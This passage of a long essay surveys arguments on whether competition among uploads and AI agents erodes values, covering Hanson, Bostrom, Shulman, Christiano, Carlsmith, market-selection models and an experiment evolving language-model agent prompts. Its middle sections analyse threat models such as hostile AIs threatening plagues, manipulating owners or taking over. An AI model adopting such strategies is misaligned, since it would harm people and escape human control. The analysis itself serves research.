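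In the earlier example, the music lovers' share of the wealth shrank, but they still got richer. Ada's position is worse because Ben's copies lower the wage her own copies depend on. She could protect herself by owning something other than her own labour, such as shares in a hardware company. Hanson recommends this to ordinary humans, who could not compete with ems for most jobs but might grow rich on investments in an economy that doubled every few weeks. Their descendants would be wealthy but would make up a shrinking part of the world.

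Lenders would speed up the process. At a wage of 120, a new copy of Ben can repay 20 a month and a new copy of Ada can repay nothing. Hanson expects investors to look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because such people are most likely to repay.

In the long run, Hanson expects selection to favour those who get the best return on everything they buy, including training and leisure. If music raised the earnings of each of Ada's copies by 20 a month, they would do exactly as well as Ben's. Wanting copies more than anyone else does is not enough, because someone who kept making them for company after they stopped covering their own costs would become numerous for a while and then run out of money.

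*The Age of Em* predicts that most wages would go to copies of the thousand or so most productive people. From the traits that go with productivity today, Hanson guesses that they would be smart, conscientious, agreeable, calm, married, religious and good at getting up early. The guess about marriage seems especially shaky, since what helps a person hold down a job may not help a piece of software. The prediction about attitudes to death follows more directly from the economics, because many jobs would suit a copy that works for an afternoon and then ends. Some people would regard this as dying, while others would see it as little worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk, and the second group could take far more of the work.

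The bioethicist James Hughes called this a radical Social Darwinism, in which competition would eliminate any uploads who wanted unions or a minimum wage. In Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, Hughes argues for redistribution and a basic income. Hanson replies that the paper was mainly a forecast, and that keeping wages far above the cost of a copy would mean preventing most possible uploads from ever existing, through population controls much harsher than China's. He also asks who would count as poor, since Ben's copies may be very rich as a group even though each has almost nothing.

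### Minds without consciousness or joy

Hanson's ems still think and feel much as people do. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways competition might later remove what makes such lives valuable.

In the first, uploads begin to outsource parts of their own minds. An upload might rent an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic itself, later hire a language module to express its thoughts, and eventually pay an executive module to examine its goals and run its life. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves gradually lose out to those that outsource. The result could be an extremely rich and sophisticated society with nobody in it whose welfare matters.

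This scenario assumes that collections of standard modules would outcompete whole minds, and that the winning collections would not be conscious. The first assumption could be wrong if a mathematics module works well only with a language module built to fit it, because bundles of modules roughly the size of a human mind might then remain the most efficient. Bostrom sees no strong reason to be confident that they would. The second assumption depends on what consciousness is, which economics cannot settle.

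In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except repetitive, high-intensity work. This could happen if humour, friendship, art, sex and play reduce fitness more than they increase it. These pleasures helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that they will help in a very different environment. People today already do not maximise their number of offspring. If they did, men would be eager to donate as much as possible to sperm banks. Bostrom explains that the environment has changed faster than human desires and that human reproduction is slow, a delay that copying would remove.

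Some of what we value might survive competition, because traits and behaviours that use a lot of resources and seem useless often survive natural selection. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it, and human music and jokes may work similarly. Bostrom doubts that this would protect much of what we value. Minds that copy themselves don't need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly, much as a lender checks a borrower's bank statements rather than their watch. Displays that did survive might be as pointless as destroying wealth to impress a rival. These arguments don't prove that joy would disappear, and *The Age of Em* suggests that productive people tend to be happier, in which case some enjoyment might persist because it raises productivity.

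Perfect copying would not prevent either scenario, just as it would not stop colonists who had locust-like values from the start. Some of the first people to upload would already be willing to give up leisure to multiply, and minds also change as they learn. Bostrom sees no good reason to rule out either outcome, though he does not claim that either is likely. He thinks that if they are the default, only a singleton could prevent them.

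Joyful minds might stay as numerous as before while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards zero. Bostrom would still count this as a disaster, because others would have used up resources that could have supported many more good lives.

### Copies that sacrifice themselves

Even Ben could lose to a better-organised competitor. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that selection would favour "superorganisms", groups of related ems whose members are willing to die for the group's shared aims.

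Much of a superorganism's advantage comes from being able to delete members freely, whereas copies that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape. People work far better at some times than at others, because they get tired, bored or distracted. A superorganism could save the state of an em working at its best, start a fresh copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on jobs of under an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best student and delete the rest.

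Deletion would also keep the members loyal. The group could test one saved em thoroughly, put a million copies of it to work, and replace them all before their experiences could change their values.

When wages barely cover hardware, a modest advantage is enough to outcompete rivals. If a superorganism gets 20 percent more work from the same computer, it can pay 120 for hardware that is worth only 100 to Ben. A superorganism would also be harder to deter in war. Shulman imagines two powers that could each destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90 percent of their own inhabitants to retaliation. Self-interested individuals would each face a 90 percent chance of death, while a superorganism could treat the losses as routine and replace them afterwards.

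Some people may already have the attitudes that selection would favour. In a 2009 survey, over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and built an exact copy elsewhere. Shulman notes that this does not show they would die for a copy that already existed alongside them. But selection would need only a few people willing to do so to start with.

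Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that sharing values has greater drawbacks than Shulman supposes. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that keeps returning to a single saved state would therefore innovate less, and its all-purpose worker might be worse at each job than a specialist. In nature and human organisations, values tend to be shared closely within a body or team but much less across a species or nation. Hanson takes this as evidence that sharing them on a large scale is hard.

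Hanson also thinks that property, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains. A copy could agree before it starts that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Ems would need property rights anyway, to stop unrelated ems from robbing or enslaving them, and applying those rights among copies of the same person would cost little more. Hanson accepts that selection would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, and that copies with the same training would find it somewhat easier to cooperate. He does not accept that this leads to groups the size of a civilisation.

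Shulman and Hanson agree that the winners would be fairly relaxed about deletion, but disagree about how much loyalty this requires. As with the contracts and bonds discussed earlier, much depends on enforcement, in this case whether deletion can be enforced against a copy that changes its mind an hour beforehand. Shulman's argument is therefore stronger between hostile states, where courts are weak, and Hanson's is stronger inside a well-run city.

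### Did any mind's goal change?

As with the music lovers and reinvestors, nobody's goal changed in the example of Ada and Ben, but the share of the population that loved music collapsed. Ada's copies could not have prevented this by guarding their goal more carefully.

Hanson expects the most extreme of the original uploads to dominate quickly. After that, he expects values to evolve further only as fast as people change with age or adjust to hardship. Someone might try to speed this up by testing drugs or even torture on copies, restarting from the same saved state whenever an experiment failed. Hanson does not advocate this, and suspects that human values are varied and flexible enough to make it unnecessary.

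An em might also edit the goals of its copies. Suppose the wage is 110, so that each copy of Ada that buys music is 10 short. Ada could make a copy with no interest in music, which would earn 10 more than it costs to run. If it sent her the difference, each such worker would support one copy that buys music. Ada would then serve her own goal by making copies that do not share it. This works only if the workers remain loyal. If they keep the surplus and multiply, Ada has created another rival like Ben. It also fails if the wage falls to 100, because the workers then have nothing to send.

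Shulman argues that even a selfish mind has a reason to edit its copies so that they care about each other as much as about themselves. Suppose A makes two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both. B can take 10 from C but will gain only 6, because the rest is lost in the struggle. A would prefer B not to do it. But if B is an exact copy of A, B will do it, because B cares about its own future and not about C's. Copying a selfish mind perfectly does not preserve what it wants, because "my future" refers to someone different in each copy. A reader of Hanson's blog post made the related point that ems that all believe the individual comes first share a value, but one that will not help them cooperate.

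### Is it worth preventing?

Hanson sees large changes in values as a normal part of history. In *The Age of Em*, he argues that new habits and attitudes come less from moral progress, and more from adapting to new circumstances, than people think. Our values differ greatly from those of our ancestors, many of whom would have found us strange. Parents may disown children who oppose their values strongly enough, but Hanson asks them to try hard to see the children's point of view first. He maintains that most ems would think it good to be an em.

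Their approval is weaker evidence than it might seem, because selection would favour minds that valued life even when it was hard. It is still some evidence, since a mind that is glad to exist may have a good life whatever process produced it. Caplan's complaint is instead that Hanson stubbornly sidelines the welfare of biological humans, the creatures readers care about.

Some changes in values are easier to accept than others. Lantz recounts a debate in *Tales from the Drift Wars* in which Hanson's opponent says she would happily change which foods she likes, but would not want to stop valuing food she likes. She worries about a future in which AIs want only profit. Hanson answers that people already want profit, but that doesn't quite address her worry that AIs would want nothing else.

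Hanson's other argument is about what a civilisation would have to give up to prevent drift. As a commenter on *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* explains it, Hanson fears that such a civilisation would have to stay quiet, perhaps settling no other stars for a billion years. People also don't know their own values well enough to say what they would endorse in very unfamiliar conditions, so it is hard for them to object to a little drift.

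The commenter accepts much of this but wants people to think for longer before they allow significant change. Progress in philosophy, or technology that improves thinking, might eventually let people judge in detail which changes are good. That progress might never come, and the delay might become permanent. But a civilisation with a billion years ahead of it has time to consider the question for more than the next ten years, and a delay of a million years would take up only a thousandth of its future.

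This seems a good argument for waiting if everyone can wait. But as in the race to launch probes, those who stop to think may lose out to those who don't. A pause long enough for reflection would require strict limits on copying, and someone would need the power to enforce them everywhere. Hanson thinks such a power would itself bring serious dangers.

### Could competition produce human values again?

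Bostrom's scenarios assume that competition tends to destroy what people value, but the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) that competition also created it. In this account, kindness, friendship and a sense of justice evolved under harsh conditions because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Curiosity and play help animals explore, and anger helps them punish cheats. Societies later turned these drives into ideals such as honour, charity and liberalism, which let larger groups work together. A society of competing AIs might develop similar values.

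Millidge also doubts that competition makes everyone the same. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, but no single species has taken over. When one becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. This is good evidence that many kinds of agent would survive, but it doesn't show whether any of them would be kind.

The argument about values depends on more conditions. Millidge expects cooperative values to evolve among agents that have roughly equal power, can gain from trade, remember one another's past behaviour and communicate well. Cheating must also be possible, because many human values exist to prevent it. And the agents must lack the computing power to calculate each time whether cheating would benefit them, so that they rely on general rules such as not stealing.

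Copied minds might not meet these conditions. If they could read one another's thoughts, they would have little need for trust. If they could merge, or send out loyal copies instead of hiring strangers, the coordination problems that have limited the size of human empires might largely disappear. Millidge thinks this could produce "super-minds" much larger than any individual, and perhaps eventually a singleton. He has some hope that a super-mind that grew by persuading others to join would have tolerable values, because its values would need to appeal to them, but this reason for hope does not apply to one that grew by copying itself.

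Several commenters on the talk were unconvinced. One argued that evolution could have solved the same problems with quite different drives, so another social, tool-using species might have instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another accepted that machines might develop trust, affection and coalitions, but saw no reason to expect these to include people or even conscious machines. This commenter argued that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only corporations would be dead. A third pointed to how humans have treated other animals, which had too little power to be worth cooperating with.

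The most detailed objection is that caring about a friend for their own sake differs from being friendly because it is useful. Agents of the second kind will betray their allies as soon as circumstances change. Habit would not restrain them for long, since people easily drop habits that stop being useful, as when someone switches to a better appointment calendar. A sufficiently capable AI could also work out when to explore or cooperate without any drive to do so, and could use extra chips to run more copies of itself instead of looking for friends.

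This objection seems largely right about final goals. Competition rewards behaviour, so it favours real affection only where affection produces the rewarded behaviour more reliably or with less effort than calculation does. That was probably true of our ancestors, who could not calculate very well. Millidge mostly agreed with the critics, replying that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but does not always. Cooperation may be common among AIs, but it need not include humans or lead to values we would consider good.

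## Copying a rival's strategy while keeping one's own goal

If competition rewards behaviour rather than final goals, an agent could copy its most successful rival's behaviour and later use the resources it gains for its own goal. The patient colonists who expand first and enjoy themselves later follow this plan. The AI researcher Paul Christiano sets out a general version of it in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). This argument is probably the best reply to the claim that agents must change their goals to survive.

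### The argument from symmetry

The name "strategy stealing" comes from a proof in game theory. In noughts and crosses and some similar games, an extra move never hurts, so if the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. They can't both win, so no such strategy exists. The proof only requires that the strategy is available to both players, not that one watches and imitates the other.

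Christiano imagines a world where people control 99 percent of resources and AIs with different goals control 1 percent. The researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that people could divide into 99 groups, each as big as the AIs' group and as good at gaining influence. By symmetry, each of the 100 groups should expect to end up with 1 percent, which leaves people with an expected 99 percent in total. This works only if people can match whatever the AIs do, so Christiano assumes that for any strategy the AIs might use, an equally large group of people has a counterpart that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can decide how to use later.

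This assumption is close to one that the original argument for goal preservation relies on, that an agent has the same options whatever its goal. If this assumption is true, the music lovers can reinvest everything, keep up with the reinvestors, and buy their concerts at the end.

An agent can plausibly copy most of its rivals' ways of gaining resources, because a method of making money works equally well whoever owns the bank account. Christiano thinks our decisions have little effect on the total resources available in the long run. They might speed up or delay our settling of distant stars by decades, but the stars change over millions of millennia. Agents therefore compete mostly over their shares of the total. Some strategies are harder to copy. An agent that prefers to work with others who share its values will find more partners if those values are common, so a majority can copy this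 strategy from a minority but not the reverse.

### Christiano's exceptions

Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not be able to build capable AIs that share their goals. If every very capable AI wants paperclips, building one is a good strategy only for someone who wants paperclips. Another is that people may struggle to pass on their goals. A sixteenth-century noble with specific wishes for the future could do little to make later generations share them. A third is that institutions may work better with some values than with others, for example if large groups are most effective when they pursue simple measures of success.

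Other exceptions arise because people have something to protect. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release a plague, and people may have no equally effective threat in return. Machines that depend on complicated infrastructure have weaknesses too, however. If an AI's goal is to do whatever its owner wants, a rival can also change that goal by manipulating the owner. People could avoid this by talking to almost nobody, but few would accept that. It may also be easier to persuade people of some goals than others.

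Bargaining can also favour a minority. Suppose 99 percent of agents want X and 1 percent want Y, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority already has nearly everything, so it has little to gain from making the same threat. Agents who don't mind if the world ends can also take risks that others avoid. Agents whose goals are easy to state precisely may find it easier to agree on a compromise. Christiano also mentions that much of our influence might come through computer simulations of civilisations like ours, but sees no particular reason why this would make the assumption false.

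The last exception is that people care about the present. If the AIs spend all of their 1 percent on influencing the future and people spend only a tenth of their 99 percent, the AIs account for about 9 percent of that spending. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage and suggests that a majority could recover some of it by taxing savers.

Surprise attacks raise a further difficulty, because two sides with the same weapons may not have the same options. If a small group can destroy a much larger one in a single strike, the larger group could have struck first only if it knew that the small group existed.

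### Wei Dai's objections

In comments on Christiano's essay, the researcher Wei Dai doubted that people could copy a superhuman strategy while remaining in charge. Dai argued that an AI that defers to its user will go along with the user's mistakes, and so will do worse than an AI that plans freely for the long term, especially if hostile AIs are looking for mistakes to exploit. One such mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to use it.

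Christiano replied that users don't have to choose the strategy themselves. They can tell the AI to acquire flexible influence and keep that influence under their control. The AI can then use everything its rivals know about which resources are worth having. Dai responded with the example of playing chess against a superhuman AI. You may know your opponent is taking better positions, but you can't do anything about it unless you let your own AI choose every move.

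A chess player can let a program choose every move without giving up the goal of winning, because the program is also designed to win. The danger is in competitions with no agreed definition of winning, where the user must specify what to aim for or trust the AI to work it out. Christiano says the AI should follow what the user would want after reflection. If the AI misjudges this, the user has handed power to a successor with a different goal.

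Dai also objected to treating the present-day advantage as minor. If people would decide on reflection that they should have cared much more about the long term, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of the value they could have gained from the universe. Dai suggested treating strategy-stealing as a goal rather than an assumption. If it proves too difficult, or wouldn't get people most of what they want, it might make more sense to seek a lead large enough to take control of the world, or to coordinate governments.

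### Which traders survive in a market

Economists have studied a similar question in financial markets, where traders with different preferences and beliefs compete for wealth. Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that, among traders with the same savings rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually own everything. If nobody does this, the winners may not be those who forecast best. Attitudes to risk are part of what a trader wants, so preferences seemed to affect who survived.

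Later work changed this conclusion for complete markets, where traders can trade claims on every possible event, such as one that pays a dollar only if it rains on Tuesday. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, found that among equally patient traders, only those with accurate expectations survive, if there are any. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that patience and beliefs alone determine survival in a much wider range of economies, as long as the total available to consume stays within fixed limits.

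#### Patience and beliefs

To see the effect of patience, suppose two investors earn the same return, but one keeps 99 percent of her wealth each period and the other keeps 95 percent. After 100 periods, the ratio of their wealth has grown by a factor of

(0.99/0.95)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 62.

If they started with equal wealth, the first investor now has about 98 percent of the combined total. Her share would be the same whether she spent the money she doesn't invest on music or on paperclips.

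Differences in beliefs can also change agents' relative wealth. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two claims pays out, and Carol and Dan save the same share of their wealth. Carol puts half of her savings on heads and half on tails. Dan thinks heads has a 60 percent chance, so he puts 60 percent of his savings on heads and 40 percent on tails. Each head multiplies the ratio of Carol's wealth to Dan's by 0.5/0.6, and each tail multiplies it by 0.5/0.4. One head and one tail together raise the ratio by about 4 percent, so after 50 of each it is about 7.7 times as large as at the start.

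Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two effects in a survival index:

*S* = log *β* − *I*

Here *β* is the trader's patience, the weight they give to the next period compared with this one. In the example with Carol and Dan, it is also the share of wealth each trader keeps. *I* measures how wrong the trader's beliefs are. For each outcome, we take the logarithm of the ratio of its true probability to the probability the trader gives it, and *I* is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the true probabilities. It is zero for accurate beliefs and positive otherwise. A trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing.

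Dan's error *I* is about 0.020. If he keeps 99 percent of his wealth and Carol keeps only 96 percent of hers, his index is −0.030 and hers is −0.041, so Dan drives her out even though she is right about the coin.

Traders who learn from experience can also lose by learning too slowly. In Blume and Easley's model, a trader who must estimate one more unknown quantity than a rival eventually learns the truth, but their wealth relative to the rival's shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of time. Imitating others may be worse still. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) cites earlier work in which traders who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule outperform those who rely on imitation or search. This doesn't weaken Christiano's argument, which depends on agents reasoning as well as their rivals do, not on copying them after the event.

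#### What an agent can copy

The survival index supports the strategy-stealing assumption because it doesn't depend on what traders eventually do with their wealth. The support is indirect, since the model has only one good to consume. The model cannot represent a goal that takes many resources to protect, or one that forbids profitable trades.

Dan can copy Carol's forecasts without changing what he wants. But patience is part of what an agent wants. An impatient trader could save as much as a patient one, but only by giving up present consumption that they value more. In the model they choose not to, and they have no reason to regret it. The results hold for Pareto optimal allocations, in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. The impatient trader keeps the same goal but loses their influence, because they have in effect traded future consumption for more consumption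 now.

The growing gap between the two investors casts doubt on Christiano's one-time advantage. Whether the gap keeps growing depends on how the less patient investor spends. Suppose the second investor puts a tenth of his wealth into a fund that keeps 99 percent each period, and spends the rest at once. He immediately falls behind by a factor of ten, but then keeps pace forever. If he instead keeps 95 percent of all his wealth each period, he falls behind by a factor of ten after about 56 periods and continues to lose ground. People who care about both the present and the distant future can therefore limit their loss by setting aside resources for the future, provided they leave those resources untouched.

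### When the market result fails

If markets are incomplete, a trader may be unable to bet against someone else's mistake. Blume and Easley give an example in which two traders can buy only one asset. The first knows that money invested in it will double, while the second wrongly expects it to triple. With the preferences in the example, the first trader invests a quarter of her wealth each period and the second invests three-eighths. Both earn the same return, but the second saves a 50 percent larger share of wealth. If they start with equal wealth, the first trader has less than 2 percent of their combined wealth after ten periods.

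She correctly predicts the return, and at that return she prefers to consume more now. She could profit from the optimist's error if she could buy a claim that paid only when he was wrong, but no such claim exists. Without one, her survival depends partly on her preferences, because they determine how her saving responds to the return she expects. She could copy the optimist's saving, but she considers that plan worse than her own.

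Preferences can matter even in complete markets if the economy keeps growing. Suppose two traders are equally patient and accurate, but one soon has enough while the other wants more almost without limit. The first expects to be richer later, so she has less reason to save. If her relative risk aversion is 2 and her rival's is 0.5, her consumption eventually grows at a quarter of the economy's rate. With 2 percent economic growth, her consumption grows by about 0.5 percent a period, so her share falls towards zero. An agent that can always put more resources to good use, such as one that makes paperclips, may therefore have an advantage over one whose goal is easier to satisfy.

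Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, also find limits to the advantage for good forecasters. It holds in economies with bounded endowments or bounded relative risk aversion, but not much further. Beyond those conditions, survival depends on how forecasting errors compare with attitudes to risk. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) assumes that trading strategies spread when they do well. In its model, whether less rational traders persist depends on how they and more rational traders affect each other's returns, and on differences in the frictions the two groups face. Blume and Easley complained in 2008 that economists often choose such dynamics out of habit, without showing that real traders learn that way.

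Reckless traders present a different problem. If a bet is equally likely to triple your money or lose all of it, someone who cares only about expected wealth will stake everything every time, because each bet raises expected wealth by half. After ten bets, they have a 1 in 1,024 chance of holding 59,049 times their original money, and otherwise they have nothing. If a thousand people try this independently, about one will probably be enormously rich after ten bets, but after twenty there is only about a 0.1 percent chance that any of them has anything left.

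Blume and Easley make a similar point against the claim that overconfident traders could thrive as a group while nearly all of them fail individually. That claim works only with an infinite number of traders, because any group of fixed size eventually disappears too. So recklessness will often hurt the reckless more than their rivals, but this doesn't protect the rivals if the bets put everyone's survival at stake, as in Christiano's exception.

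### Goals with a built-in disadvantage

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this question in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* Carlsmith expects people to become uncompetitive as workers, but points out that their values could still compete. When someone hires a security guard to protect their children, the guard's work serves the employer's values. AIs could similarly earn money, fight and negotiate for people. Carlsmith asks whether some goals would still be at a disadvantage if people had learned how to make AIs do this faithfully.

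Locust-like values are Carlsmith's most worrying case. A paperclip maximiser would fall behind a locust because, as in the contest for a second galaxy, it could keep up only by burning resources that it wanted for paperclips. It would still have little reason to adopt the locust's goal, since a future full of locusts would contain no paperclips.

*Moral limits on means* make copying a rival a more direct threat to an agent's own goal. A paperclip maximiser may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when a more scrupulous agent is not. If the scrupulous agent avoids lying only because lying usually backfires, it can start lying without changing its final goal. But if it values honesty for its own sake, becoming a liar means giving up part of what it wants. It might still accept that to save the rest, or hire a less scrupulous delegate. Honesty can also help an agent win allies, as Miller and colleagues'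 games showed, so the limit is not always a disadvantage.

Sometimes the agent could copy the winning strategy but hates what it involves, such as suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Copying it leaves the agent's goal unchanged but damages what the agent cares about, so the agent has to decide how much harm a larger share of resources is worth. Carlsmith notes that liberal economies have competed well for about a hundred years, which is a small sample of the possible political arrangements. A comment on Christiano's essay suggests that a hostile AI might choose a cruel method so that others would refuse to copy it. Christiano was unsure whether this was possible.

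An agent may also have vulnerable dependants. If it wants to keep biological humans alive, it must use resources to protect them, and rivals can threaten them. It could remove this weakness by ceasing to care about them, but that would usually work against its present goal, because it would abandon the people it wanted to protect. It will probably give up resources instead, unless the threat is so severe that it would lose the humans even if it kept the goal.

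If one set of values is easier to persuade people of than others, its supporters can change the goals of people who would otherwise have competed with them. Anyone who refuses to listen keeps their goal but has fewer allies. Persuasion is not always a loss, because someone who cares about finding the truth may want to hear a good argument even if it changes what they value.

Less reflective agents can act sooner and might never notice that their strategy causes harm they would object to. Competition doesn't pressure a more careful rival to change its goal, but the rival might have to stop thinking before it knows what that goal requires. It could then win the resources and use them in ways that serve its goal poorly.

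The remaining item on Carlsmith's list is the effort needed to prevent value drift. An agent that doesn't care what its successors want can skip checking them. A more careful agent must either fall behind or accept some risk that its successors will have different goals.

#### How much the list proves

In the discussion after the talk, someone objected that these failures could also hold back bad agents, who may have scruples or something fragile to protect. Carlsmith agreed that it is "a little cheat-sy" to compare good values with whichever rival would beat them. No goal is likely to be as competitive as every other possible goal, so the assumption is bound to fail against some possible rival. The important question is whether the rivals that actually appear have an advantage.

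Agents might not need to be complete locusts to gain an advantage. Carlsmith suggests that they gain one as they come to value power and growth for their own sake, which could gradually push goals in that direction. A lineage's goals would then change, unlike when a locust defeats an agent whose goals stay the same. But Carlsmith doubts that agents can be put in a single ranking of competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, so the winner may depend on where the contest takes place.

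A world of locusts might also contain more of value than the name suggests. They would need to build spaceships and solve new problems, which would probably require intelligence, and many would be conscious if any sufficiently sophisticated mind is conscious. Carlsmith still thinks unrestrained competition is likely enough to be terrible that we should not simply let it happen.

### Races that agreement can fix

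Carlsmith thinks people often confuse these disadvantages with races that hurt everyone. In an arms race, both sides may build large arsenals only because they fear each other. Both would prefer smaller ones, so an agreement that each could trust would help both. The same is true of two colonisers racing for a second galaxy.

A locust gains nothing from an agreement to burn less, because burning is its goal. Carlsmith compares cooperating with it to cooperating with a leopard or a program that always defects. Better technology for making binding promises would therefore help with the first problem but not the second.

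The contrast is slightly too sharp, since even a locust might accept a treaty if fighting would use up resources it wants to consume. Suppose war would destroy 20 units out of 100, leaving 64 for a ruthless side and 16 for a scrupulous one. A treaty could give them 80 and 20. Both would do better, but the scrupulous side would still get only a fifth. A treaty can prevent the losses of war, but it usually won't remove the advantage that would have decided the war.

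Competition through markets has a similar limit. Another audience member suggested that markets reward goodness, because firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve buyers in proportion to how much each can pay. If locusts or unconscious machines own most of the wealth, an efficient market will mostly serve them.

When a goal puts those who hold it at a real competitive disadvantage, Carlsmith turns to preventing some agents from arising or growing too strong, but warns that the control this requires is also dangerous.

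### Will values and competition decouple?

Many theorists expect competition to stop shaping values, or "decouple" from them, once agents can pass on their goals perfectly. The goals that existed at that moment would then determine the rest of history. A 2022 online essay argues that this may never happen, and gives continued competition at least a 30 percent chance.

Agents with some values seem likely to gain more resources than agents with others. For example, hard workers might outcompete hedonists. The usual reply is that hedonists can copy the workers' strategy, but this assumes that they can ensure, without using any resources, that their future selves and successors will still want enjoyment. An agent that is happy for almost any successor to have power does not need to check its successors' values.

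Suppose a lineage can choose how carefully to check each generation of successors:

| Growth spent on checks | Successors that stray from the goal | Growth of faithful successors, compared with a lineage that never checks or strays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 2% | 1% | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0% | 0.90 |

The middle choice, spending 2 percent on checks, produces the most faithful successors, so even an agent that cares only about its present goal should accept some drift. Over many generations, that drift creates new goals for selection to act on. After 100 generations, the lineage that spends 2 percent on checks is about 13 percent as large as one that never checks, and only about 37 percent of its members still have the original goal. An agent that cares which goal its successors hold has lost heavily, even with the best available policy.

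The essay supports this with examples from human history. Many colonies and mercenaries broke with the countries that sent them, yet some of those colonies became very influential. The most powerful societies today are not those that try hardest to control what their members think. These examples suggest that tolerating change can bring power, but they don't show why. For instance, open societies may be richer because their members can share information and start businesses, and these benefits may not depend on letting values drift.

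Machines could also make checking much easier, as with the probes that compare copies of their instructions. But this works only for exact copies. An agent that builds a successor with a new kind of mind has no original to compare it with, which is why Salib expected AIs to hesitate before improving themselves.

The pressure should therefore be greatest while designs are changing quickly. The essay similarly conjectures that agents near unclaimed territory or new ideas gain most from expanding recklessly and find their successors hardest to check. If technology eventually stops improving, agents can copy themselves, and keeping a goal may put them at almost no disadvantage. Competition could then stop shaping agents' values, though the original goals might already have disappeared by then.

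Continued competition would undermine plans that rely on an AI gaining resources for people while keeping exactly the goal they gave it. The author sees this as partly offset, because competition would also make it harder for an AI with an arbitrary fixed goal to take over everything. The author guesses that a future run by AIs that had evolved through this competition would be about 10 percent as good as one where humans stayed in control, and suggests trying to build successors whose success we would welcome for its own sake.

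Even if competition continues, agents need not all end up with the same values. Living things still carry arbitrary features inherited from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since. Our choices about the first powerful AIs could therefore have lasting effects even if none of their goals survived unchanged.

*We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026) gives another reason to think that the starting point matters. It accepts that ruthless strategies would probably win if many equally intelligent agents, drawn at random from all possible designs, had to compete for survival. But developers build new models from earlier ones, and computing power is expensive, so they will probably explore only a tiny fraction of those designs. The first superintelligence may be a recognisable descendant of existing models such as Claude. This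 fits Carlsmith's reason for hope, that the search for competitors may never reach the values that would beat ours. The argument is more convincing for the first generation of powerful AIs than for the long run, since those AIs could go on to explore designs that their makers never tried.

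## Language-model agents under market selection

Anyone who runs an AI agent can copy it and change its instructions within minutes. Researchers can therefore put populations of agents into competition, instead of reasoning about colonists or uploads that do not exist yet.

The agents in these experiments run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An agent's system prompt contains standing instructions that the model reads before each task. Rewriting the prompt can change the agent's behavior without changing the model.

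### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up a market with 20 agents. All of them ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. What they had to pay depended on the market:

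- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500.
- In the token market, agents paid 1 for every token they wrote (a token is a word or part of a word). Wrong answers cost nothing.

An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The new agent used the rewritten prompt and started with 1,000 units. The researchers ran each market ten times.

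The agents had no information about the payments or bankruptcies, received no feedback, and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts had no more information than they did. No agent could plan to satisfy the market, yet the two populations ended up very different. The table also includes a neutral condition without payments.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
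|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

At first, agents lost money at about the same rate in both markets. An agent that is right 37 percent of the time loses an average of 215 a round in the accuracy market, and one that writes 309-token answers loses 209 a round in the token market. At either rate, an agent would typically go bankrupt in its fifth round. To break even, an agent needs 80 percent accuracy in the first market or 100-token answers in the second. By the last round, the average agent in the accuracy market was making a profit, while the average agent in the token market was still losing 60 a round.

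### Why accuracy fell when only tokens cost money

The model is much more likely to get a long multiplication right if it writes out the steps, but the steps use tokens. In the token market, agents whose prompts discouraged this therefore lost money more slowly, and rewritten copies of their prompts gradually filled the market, even though no rule rewarded wrong answers. Prompts from the final rounds include "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word", while those from the final rounds of the accuracy market include "Double-check your calculations".

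Biologists call characteristics that change together like this correlated traits. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was about as strong in the neutral condition as in the two markets, so it comes from the model rather than the payments.

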